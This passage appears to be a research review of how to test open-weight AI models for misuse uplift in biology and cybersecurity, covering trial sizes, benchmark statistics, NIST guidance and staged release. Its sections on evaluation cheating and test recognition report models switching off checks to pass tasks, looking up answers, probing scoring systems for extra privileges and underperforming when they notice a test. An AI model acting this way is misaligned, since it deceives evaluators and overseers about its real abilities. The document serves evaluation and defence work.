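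The tasks were modelled on reverse genetics, building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that carries the gene for a glowing protein. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff mixed the finished samples across groups before scoring, so the scorers did not know who had used a model.

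Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Other measures favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Across four tasks, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five of the trial's tasks in an analysis they had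 not planned in advance. They estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Heavy users of the models were no more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells.

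The trial tested models from mid-2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to participants in August. All are closed-weight models, but they ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests, so the trial was closer to what a self-hosting user would experience. The models may still have refused some requests. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or link the tasks into one project, so the trial does not show whether a novice could do all of that.

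### Other trials in biology and cybersecurity

Models of the same generation looked far more helpful in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of 57 novices who worked only on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each. A comparison of published uplift studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), gives the novice study's overall result as a 4.16-fold rise in accuracy.

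The two results can both be right, because a model can answer a written question, but a laboratory worker still has to turn an answer into living cells and correct DNA. Also, only ten people answered the written questions in the computer study, however many questions each answered.

Two trials from 2024 found no significant uplift. One involved 15 teams working on biological threats (p = 0.64), and the other involved 30 experts using Anthropic's Claude 3. A later trial reported that Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. Its published statistics are only descriptive, so they do not show how much of the improvement could be due to chance.

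*Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial of penetration testing, attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use the coding agent Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could not use any language model. Two experts scored the severity of 128 findings, and a third reviewed their disagreements.

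With 20 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more, although matching participants by experience helps somewhat. The researchers also let the same agent attack the network alone, with the same testing budget, and it did not gain a foothold on any internal machine.

### How many participants a trial needs

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a task without a model, and evaluators want to know whether a model raises that to 10%. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

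n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the model makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With the numbers filled in,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432

The trial therefore needs 864 people for 80% power, or about 1,160 for 90%. Evaluators who test only for an increase, and not for the possibility that the model hinders people, would need about 680 for 80% power. Detecting a larger effect would take far fewer people.

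| Success without and with the model | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 864 |
| 5% and 15% | 138 | 276 |
| 5% and 20% | 73 | 146 |

The laboratory trial was about the right size to detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 20%. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, 19% without models and 40% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, but the tasks were harder than expected. With 76 people per group, the formula gives only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Hong and colleagues, who tested only for an increase, put their chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at about 36%.

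The null result still rules out the 27% success rate in the forecast. Four of the 77 people with a model succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for their success rate ends at about 13%. A very small study rules out less, because even if none of 20 participants succeeds, the interval extends to about 17%. A report of "no significant uplift" therefore means little unless it also gives the largest effect that the data allow.

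Most uplift studies are much too small to detect a doubling from 5%. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants. A crossover design needs fewer people because each person works both with and without the model, which makes differences between people matter less. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of whether models help software developers repair security flaws, uses this design and has a target of 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. Crossover designs suit short tasks better than weeks of laboratory work, since someone who has learned to grow cells with a model can't unlearn it before working without one.

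Researchers can also learn about people who never finish by measuring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did. But an attacker who gets further and still fails has not caused the harm, so the success rate should remain the main result.

### Which version of the model participants should use

A trial that used only the released model would leave out the "uncensored" copies that attackers can often download. Anthropic's 2024 trial is a partial precedent because it included a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

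The harmless stand-in task complicates the choice because the shipped model may be less likely to refuse to help with a harmless virus than with a dangerous one. Participants might therefore get more help from the shipped model than an attacker with an openly harmful aim would.

To estimate the worst case, evaluators should give participants a copy of the model with its refusals removed. They should also use malicious fine-tuning on that copy only if the attacker they are considering could do that training or find the resulting model online.

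Evaluators could add a third group that uses the shipped model to see how much its refusals hold people back. A small difference would be expensive to detect, because distinguishing a success rate of 8% from one of 10% would take about 3,200 people in each group. Automated tests can compare the two versions of the model much more cheaply, but they would not show how people respond to a refusal.

Volunteers should not have access to a modified model outside the study. In the laboratory trial, participants could use the models only on the study's devices and only during sessions. The same arrangement would work for an open-weight model run on a server that the researchers control.

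### How long a result stays valid

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays the same throughout a trial, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model can change it mid-study without telling the researchers. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

The result can still go out of date, because people get better at using models and developers build new tools around the same weights. Another interviewee complained that studies often confuse how well people can use a model now with how well they could use it after a few more years of practice. The later ability matters more for an open-weight release, since nobody can withdraw the weights. Evidence that a model doesn't help attackers may be out of date within months, whereas evidence that it does stays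 relevant for as long as copies exist, unless defences improve.

Trials of closed-weight models can give early warning about open-weight ones. In May 2026, about nine months after the laboratory trial ended, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be level with GPT-5 in general ability. By then, the trial was a rough guide to what novices might do with the best open-weight models. It is a weaker guide to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came later. Models with similar general scores also may not be equally useful in a laboratory.

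### Whether automated tests can replace trials

The first advantage of automated tests is speed, since evaluators can run a benchmark on a new model within days and repeat it on every modified copy. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work with novices in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. To test a newer model, they would have to recruit another group, because the first has already learned the tasks.

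Automated tests also make more sense as models need less human help. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have already completed attacks on simulated networks without human guidance. Once a model can carry out an attack alone, there is little reason to spend months finding out whether it could help a novice do the same.

Automated tests can overstate or understate how much a model helps people do harm. In biology, computer-based scores made mid-2025 models look much more useful than they proved to be in the laboratory. In cybersecurity, automated tests could understate the help a model gives. The agent in *Beyond Automation* made no progress inside the network on its own, but that does not show that a person using it would also fail. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, and someone with modest skills might have helped it continue. A test that ends when the model gets stuck does not measure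 what a person and the model could do together.

In cybersecurity, evaluators can rely mostly on automated tests, because the model can carry out the attack itself and a simulated network can record whether it succeeds. Occasional human trials would show how much people add when an agent gets stuck. In laboratory biology, automated tests cannot yet replace human trials, but they can help evaluators decide which models to test in one. They would be more useful if researchers knew how much a given rise in a benchmark score changes people's success in the laboratory. Finding out would require several trials of the same tasks with models of different ability, but the trial by Hong and colleagues covers essentially one generation of models.

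### NIST's draft guidance

On 24 November 2026, CAISSI released the first public draft of its guidance on uplift studies, NIST SP 2400-801, "Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February 2027, so the guidance may still change. ExecutiveGov reported that the centre drafted separate guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, while it was still called CAISI.

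To work for open-weight models, the final guidance would have to specify which version of the weights evaluators should give participants, which tools to provide, and how much training to offer in using them. It should also require any study that makes a claim about marginal risk to include a control group with existing open-weight models, because comparing against a group without AI measures the model's total effect.

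Before the trial, evaluators should state how large a rise in success would matter and show that they have enough participants to detect it. They should first run a pilot study to check how many people succeed without a model. Hong and colleagues ran pilot tests and consulted experts, but still expected almost three times the success rate they found in the control group. A larger pilot, or a rule for adding participants when success is rarer than planned, would reduce the risk of ending up with too few participants.

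The guidance should also specify when to repeat a trial, such as when the model's scores on relevant automated tests rise substantially after someone builds better tools for it. Until then, evaluators should report a null result as a limit, for example "this study rules out a success rate above 13% for novices with these models", and give the date and the tasks.

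## Reporting results that others can check

A risk test is valid if it measures the ability its designers care about, and repeatable if another team that runs it gets about the same result. Scores are comparable if the differences between them come from the models, not from how evaluators ran the test. Published reports often leave out the details readers need to judge these three properties. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured and that some lack error bars.

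Open weights should make a test easy to repeat, yet GLM-5.2 has three published scores on ExploitBench: 21.4%, 24% and 24.4%.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

On 30 January 2026, CAISI released the first draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers benchmarks that software grades. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. An attacker who can retry in private needs less reliability than a business does, but the success rate still determines how many attempts an attack takes on average.

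The draft seems to be the only version so far. NIST's news list for the centre had no later version in early December 2026, though the list may be incomplete.

In July, government testing bodies from the United States, Britain, the European Union and seven other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide that builds on the draft. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that evaluators should always use the same scoring rules for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Tests of open-weight models usually have this aim, because attackers will use whatever works best.

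Searching for the best settings inflates the score. Suppose an evaluator tries 40 settings that are equally good, and chance typically moves each score by 2 points. The highest of the 40 scores will be about 4 points too high on average. The guide therefore tells evaluators to choose settings on one group of tasks and report the score on another. It suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final score as a starting point. On ExploitBench, that would leave only 8 to 12 of the 41 vulnerabilities, too few for a precise result. Tuning on other hacking tasks and keeping all 41 for the final run would be better.

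The guide does not cover uplift studies or tests of safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. These three kinds of test supply much of the evidence on open-weight risk, so a report on an open-weight model could follow the guide and still be incomplete.

### A fixed test or similar questions

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises NIST AI 800-3, which CAISI and another NIST laboratory published in February 2026. It distinguishes two possible meanings of a score such as 80%. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

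If a model always gets the same 80 questions right on a 100-question test, its benchmark accuracy is 80% however many times the test is repeated. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because another 100 questions of the same kind might include more or fewer that it can't answer. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a result, is 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%.

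The calculation can be written for *n* questions with *K* runs of each:

(error in benchmark accuracy)² ≈ W / nK

(error in generalized accuracy)² ≈ V / n + W / nK

W measures how inconsistent the model is when it answers the same question repeatedly, and V measures how much its success rate varies from question to question. Repeating the same questions more times reduces only the part that contains W. Evaluators need more questions to reduce the part that contains V.

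NIST applied these ideas to 22 models on three common benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual shortcut, which divides the spread of question scores by √n, gave intervals that were valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

AI 800-3 also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. It also reveals patterns that averages don't show. For example, the tested AI models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one on data tables and one on logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy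 question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next.

Generalized accuracy matters more for most risk decisions because attackers choose their own targets. But evaluators have to define "similar questions" specifically. A sample of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine may support a claim about other V8 flaws of the same age and type, but a claim about Firefox requires a test on Firefox.

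### Three scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI reported the lowest of the three ExploitBench scores, 21.4%, in its report of 8 July. The 24% comes from the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later. Z.ai published the 24.4% in August, in a table comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3.

The second and third figures may be the same measurement. Z.ai's table also lists 32.2% for Kimi K3, which rounds to the 32% that UK AISI and CAISI reported. Z.ai describes its ExploitBench procedure only for GLM-5.3, so it might have taken the older models' scores from another source. If so, the close match between 24% and 24.4% does not show that two teams independently got the same result.

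The table compares the settings CAISI reported for GLM-5.2 with those Z.ai gives for its own test of GLM-5.3. The joint assessment does not list the settings used to obtain its 24% figure.

| Setting | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Inspect's agent, adjusted to resemble the original | Claude Code |
| Length of run | 300 messages | 300 rounds |
| Automatic reminders to the model | On | Not stated |
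| Runs per vulnerability | Not stated | Three |
| How runs combine | Not stated | Every flag captured in any run counts |
| Precision of the weights | FP8 | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Maximum |
| Internet access | Not stated | Approved sites only |

The rule for combining runs could explain the whole difference between 24.4% and 21.4%. Lee and Brumley (2026), who introduced the benchmark in *ExploitBench*, ran each task three times and counted a flag if the model captured it at least once. If a model has a 60% chance of capturing a flag in each run, its expected credit is 0.6 when the three runs are averaged and 0.94 (1 − 0.4³) under the combined rule. A combined score of 24.4% and an average of 21.4% would mean that each run captured, on average, 88% of the flags captured across all three. That is plausible if the model mostly captures the easy early flags.

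The reminders could also affect results. Lee and Brumley's program can prompt a model to submit its work if it has gone 50 turns without doing so, warn it when it has used three-quarters of its turns, and ask it to continue if it stops early. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control over the browser engine's memory on 22 vulnerabilities, compared with 13 without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Lee and Brumley therefore left reminders out of their main results, but CAISI used them.

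The choice of agent program can have a similar effect. GPT-5.5 reached the same stage on 13 vulnerabilities when run in the standard program and on 20 when run in OpenAI's own coding program, and the average cost per run fell from $51 to $10. Nobody has published a comparable test of GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, so the size and direction of the effect on that model are unknown.

Chance is harder to rule out than CAISI's error bar suggests. CAISI reports a standard error of 0.9 points, which gives an interval of about 19.6% to 23.2%, just below 24%. CAISI doesn't explain how it calculated the error, but the standard formula gives 0.9 if every flag on every vulnerability in three runs counts as a separate trial (41 × 16 × 3 = 1,968 trials). The same calculation reproduces the errors CAISI reported for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

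If CAISI did calculate the standard error that way, 0.9 points is too small for a claim about other V8 flaws. Results for flags on the same vulnerability are closely related, because a model that can't make the program crash will rarely go on to control it. In the extreme case, where a model captured either all or none of the flags for each vulnerability, there would be only 41 separate results and the standard error would be 6.4 points. The right standard error for generalized accuracy probably lies between 0.9 and 6.4 points.

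A 3-point difference would rarely change a decision by itself. The same unexplained choices matter more in the comparison with GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% in Z.ai's test. GLM-5.3 is almost certainly better at writing exploits, but part of the 30-point rise could come from a different agent program or way of combining runs. Anyone with enough hardware can check this by running both models with identical settings.

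### What one success in ten can show

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in one of ten attempts (10%). Many true success rates could have produced that result. A standard way to find the plausible range is to rule out the rates that would make the result surprising.

At the low end, one success or more should have only a 2.5% chance of happening:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.3%

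At the high end, one success or fewer should have a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 45%

Kimi K3 also reached arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench vulnerabilities. The confidence interval for its success rate p runs from zero to about 9%, where the upper end solves (1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.025.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
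| Second most reliable closed-weight model, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Most reliable closed-weight model, The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Kimi K3, code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 0% to 9% |

The range matters because an attacker can try again. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 3% if the true success rate were 0.3%, and nearly 100% if it were 45%. The test therefore shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but gives little indication of how often it would succeed.

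Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally reliable. If Kimi K3 and the best closed-weight model had the same true rate, a split at least as uneven as one against seven would happen only about 2% of the time. A split at least as uneven as one against six would happen about 6% of the time, so it is weaker evidence of a difference.

More attempts would make the estimate much more precise. Ten successes in 100 attempts, for example, would narrow the estimated success rate to between 5% and 18%. UK AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 100 attempts would cost about $4,600, which is small compared with the cost of building the test range. Testers who have only brief access to a hosted model may not have time for 100 attempts, but they can complete the rest once the weights are public.

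These intervals assume that the trials are independent and share one success rate. That assumption is doubtful but defensible for the ten network attacks. If the testers reset the network each time, one attempt should not affect the next. But the testers did not control how Moonshot ran the model, and a hosting fault could have impaired all ten attempts. The interval also applies only to this network and does not measure how often the model would succeed on others.

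The assumption is weaker for ExploitBench, because its 41 vulnerabilities differ in difficulty and all come from the same browser engine. Lee and Brumley found that most models did better on one family of WebAssembly flaws, in which the engine confuses one type of data with another, than on flaws in the compiler. A model that lacks one technique may therefore fail on a whole family. If the 41 results carried as much information as only ten independent ones, the upper limit would be 31% rather than 9%. Kimi K3 would still be well below the most capable models, which succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41, or about half.

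### Why the public and private software tests disagree

GLM-5.2 scored 14 points below Mythos Preview on SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, and 38 points below it on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. The difference between those gaps is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Contamination of the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, is an obvious possible explanation, but CAISI's description of the private test, PortBench, as "uncontaminated" does not prove that GLM-5.2 had trained on the public one. Mythos Preview might also have been trained on the public tasks, which would have raised both scores and left the gap between them little changed.

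Part of the pattern comes from a ceiling on scores. Mythos Preview scored 89.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, so it could not have led by 38 points unless GLM-5.2 had scored far lower. Comparing odds instead of percentages largely removes this problem. Mythos Preview's odds of success were 2.8 times GLM-5.2's on the public test (8.6 against 3.0) and 5.6 times on the private one (4.0 against 0.72). The private gap is still larger, but it is twice the public one when measured in odds, compared with almost three times in percentage points. Given the published errors, the remaining difference is only a little more than chance could explain. The comparison is rough because PortBench scores are the share of hidden checks that the new program passes, not the share of tasks solved.

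Other models' scores also suggest that contamination does not fully explain GLM-5.2's lower score on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified. GLM-5.2 dropped 34 points, compared with 26 for Opus 4.8 and only 3 for GPT-5.5, so the drops for these two closed-weight American models differ by 23 points. Either contamination varies a lot among American models too, or some models are much worse at rewriting a program in another language than at repairing one. CAISI also gave models twice the token budget on PortBench, which may have helped those that use long runs well.

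The scores are consistent with some contamination but don't establish it. A better test would use new repair tasks in the same format as SWE-Bench Verified, made from bugs that programmers fixed after Z.ai published GLM-5.2. The downloaded weights cannot have changed since then, so the model cannot have been trained on those fixes. If GLM-5.2's score fell much further on the new tasks than the scores of models with similar results on the public ones, contamination would become the most likely explanation. Evaluators who have the weights could also check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a task's original wording compared with a paraphrase, although this would be indirect evidence.

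### Public questions, private questions and AITE

Anyone can inspect a public benchmark, find broken questions and repeat somebody else's test. SWE-Bench Verified's organisers, for example, publish logs of many submissions, so when users discovered that agents could find future fixes in a project's stored history, other people could check which results this had affected. But later models may learn from the published questions.

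Private test questions stay useful for longer than public ones, but readers have to trust the people who wrote them. Readers of PortBench results cannot check whether the tasks are fair, whether the scoring works or whether the choice of tasks favours some models. Outside checking is more valuable here because the political leaders who oversee CAISI have an interest in the results.

CAISI kept PortBench's tasks away from Z.ai by hosting GLM-5.2 itself, but it had to send the tasks to cloud services to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models. There is no evidence that anyone trained on the tasks. Still, a report on a private benchmark should state which companies' systems have processed the tasks and on what terms, because a leak through those systems would favour the closed-weight models.

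NIST (2026) describes the testbed for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) as "sequestered", meaning that developers submit models to a closed environment for testing on data they have not seen. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), organisations can also supply data and have NIST measure leading models on it. NIST scores every model with the same data and metrics and publishes the results.

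AITE reduces contamination and the temptation for developers to report only their best tests, but outsiders must still trust NIST about the questions. Participation is voluntary, and the first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, not misuse. NIST could extend this design to dangerous capabilities, and open-weight models would suit it well because testers can run them on machines with no outside connection.

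For risk tests, it seems best for evaluators to publish a representative set of sample tasks with full logs and keep the rest private. They could let a second testing body inspect and run the private tasks, and publish a digital fingerprint of them before testing so that nobody can change them unnoticed. They could publish a private test when they retire it, provided the tasks would not help attackers.

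### When a model cheats

A model can get a high score without the ability a test is meant to measure. In 2025 CAISI used an AI-based reviewer to search the logs of its earlier tests, then had people check the successful cases the reviewer found. CAISI distinguishes *solution contamination*, in which an agent finds the answer during the test, from contamination of the training data. Solution contamination can occur even when the questions were written after the model's release.

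On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found answers online in three cases and o3 in one. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left one puzzle's answer in a file agents could open. On SWE-Bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix, and o4-mini passed five tasks by making changes such as switching off the check that had revealed the bug.

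Cheating on five of 498 tasks raises a score by only one percentage point, so this kind of cheating cannot explain GLM-5.2's results on the two software tests unless the model cheated far more often than those CAISI checked. Small benchmarks are more vulnerable, since cheating on three of the 40 Cybench puzzles would add 7.5 points if each puzzle had a single attempt. The models in this review are also old by now, and newer ones may be better at finding loopholes.

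Whether a run counts as a success depends on the purpose of the test. In one test, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server failed. A criminal who wanted the server offline might not care about the difference, but an evaluator who counted the run as a success would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o could exploit the flaw.

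Internet access raises the same problem, because blocking it stops models from copying answers but also removes a resource that real attackers have. After its review, CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to let models in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites. This is a sensible default for measuring skill. For a worst-case estimate, evaluators could add a separate run with full access and report both scores.

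CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends clear rules as well as technical barriers. CAISI's old instructions for one test forbade models to look up more details of a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it legitimate for them to download the vulnerable program's source code. A model that followed the rule strictly could score lower than one that ignored it, so the score partly measured how strictly a model followed the rule. Evaluators should enforce the rules they state by discarding runs that break them or marking those runs as failures.

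Good design can stop some cheating before it affects the score. ExploitBench checks whether an exploit can read memory by hiding a new random number there and asking for it. It repeats the check three times with the memory arranged differently, and counts a flag only if the exploit works every time. In 615 runs, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses that the models had found or guessed, and none earned a flag that way. Lee and Brumley also found 19 serious cases of models probing the scoring system or trying to gain extra privileges, all unsuccessful.

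These defences also make it harder for a model to score by memorising a published exploit. The model can still use techniques it learned from such exploits, and this should be allowed because human attackers learn the same way.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models behave differently when they notice signs of a test, such as artificial names or an unusually tidy network. A model might refuse more often or perform below its ability, which would make it look safer than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report whenever a model mentions that it is being tested, and to discuss how this may have affected the result. These reports can miss cases, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

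People who hold the weights have more ways to investigate. They can read all of the model's reasoning text, whereas providers of closed-weight models may show only part of it. They can also look for internal activity that differs between tests and ordinary use, then suppress it and see whether the score changes. Keller and colleagues list using a model's reasoning and internal activity in measurement as an open question, so evaluators should treat such results as supporting evidence. Fine-tuning the model for the task is a more practical check, since a large jump in the score after a little training suggests that the first score understated what the model could do.

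### A reporting sheet for open-weight tests

The sheet below lists the details another team would need to repeat or challenge a result. Evaluators should fill in one sheet for each version of the weights they test: as released, with refusals removed, and after training for the dangerous task. The last column fills in the sheet for CAISI's ExploitBench result for GLM-5.2, which is better documented than most. "Not stated" means that CAISI's report does not give the answer for this test, not that CAISI failed to do something.

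| Item | What to report | CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The threat, the attacker and the decision the result should inform | Comparison with leading US and Chinese models; no specific attacker |
| Weights | Source, date and digital fingerprint of the files | Hugging Face; no fingerprint |
| Changes | Safeguards removed, training data, cost and skilled hours | None; model-level safeguards left on |
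| Running the model | Hardware, software, precision and all generation settings | CAISI's cloud servers, named chips, FP8, Z.ai's recommended settings |
| Check for faults | A known result that the testers reproduced, including a long agent task | Two question-and-answer benchmarks; no agent task |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, number of tasks and any left out | All 41 vulnerabilities, in CAISI's own version |
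| Agent | Program, tools, instructions and reminders | Inspect's agent, with reminders on |
| Budget | Limits on messages, tokens, time and money | 300 messages per task |
| Tuning | Settings tried, and the tasks used to choose them | Not stated |
| Attempts | Runs per task and the rule for combining them | Not stated |
| Result | Overall score, complete successes and results for each task | 21.4%; complete exploits not stated |
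| Uncertainty | Interval, formula, and whether it covers only these tasks or similar ones | Standard error of 0.9 points; formula not stated |
| Baseline | Models compared, their safeguards and any differences in set-up | Three closed-weight models, with system-level safeguards off |
| Contamination | Whether tasks are public, their dates and who has had access | Public benchmark; vulnerabilities from 2024 or later |
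| Cheating | Internet access, rules, method of reviewing logs and runs discarded | Not stated |
| Test recognition | How often the model mentioned a test, and any further checks | Not stated |
| Outside checking | Published logs and code, withheld material and who may inspect it | Public benchmark, but no published logs for this test |
| Validity over time | Test date and events that should prompt a new test | 8 July 2026; no trigger for retesting |

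## Deciding on release and testing again afterwards

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so before testing, it should decide which results would stop the release. Once it has announced a launch date, it has a strong incentive to accept an inconvenient score.

### Setting a limit in advance

A usable limit specifies the version of the model, the attacker's budget, the task and the highest acceptable success rate. For example, a developer might promise to withhold the weights unless tests show that a copy modified for $10,000 can write complete exploits for fewer than 10% of flaws like those in ExploitBench. The model passes if the modified copy completes none of the 41 exploits, because the upper end of the 95% interval for its success rate is then about 9%. A single success raises the upper end to about 13%, so the model fails even though its measured rate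 is only 2.4%.

Using the top of the interval makes uncertainty count against release, and a developer that wants a clearer result can run more tasks. A rule based on the measured rate would reward developers for running small tests, because a model that can complete 15% of such exploits has a 20% chance of completing none in a test of ten.

The developer should also say what it will do with a model that fails. It could retrain the model on filtered data, for instance, or offer it only through an API.

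### Staged access

A developer can also give small groups access to a model before deciding whether to give it to everyone else. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of the main reasons was the model's skill at writing exploits. In Anthropic's tests, the model could turn separate flaws into building blocks and combine these into a complete attack. Selected defenders used it through Project Glasswing and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

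Anthropic can keep a closed-weight model at that stage for as long as it likes and cut off any partner that misuses it. With an open-weight model, these restrictions end when the developer releases the weights, so the earlier stages are useful only for what people learn and fix during them.

A developer could first let outside testers modify the weights on secured machines, then offer the model to vetted defenders through an API, and then open the API to the public while watching for misuse. Each stage should end with a result, such as a passed tampering test or fixes for the worst flaws the model has found, rather than on a set date.

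### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a short version of staged access in August 2026. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai publicly tied the release to a waiting period rather than to a test result.

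Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company expected, according to the model card on Hugging Face. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 with a two-hour limit per task, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. With six hours it solved 130. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Anthropic's Mythos 5 solved 181 and 247 under the same limits. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. All these scores come from Z.ai. They suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at turning them into attacks.

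During the two weeks, Z.ai limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* calls this a "trusted access" program. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. A new disclosure site listed more than 2,400 flaws that Z.ai said its models had found, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai rated over 1,000 of the flaws critical or high.

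Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, on 28 August. It seems to have released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, appeared before the main model's weights were out and reported that Z.ai had already published Flash's.

### What outside testers found

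CAISI published the first of four outside assessments on 17 September. It gave GLM-5.3 three attempts at each ExploitBench task and kept the best, for an average of about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This score is not comparable with one from a single attempt. CAISI also estimated that the model was about four months behind leading American systems, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

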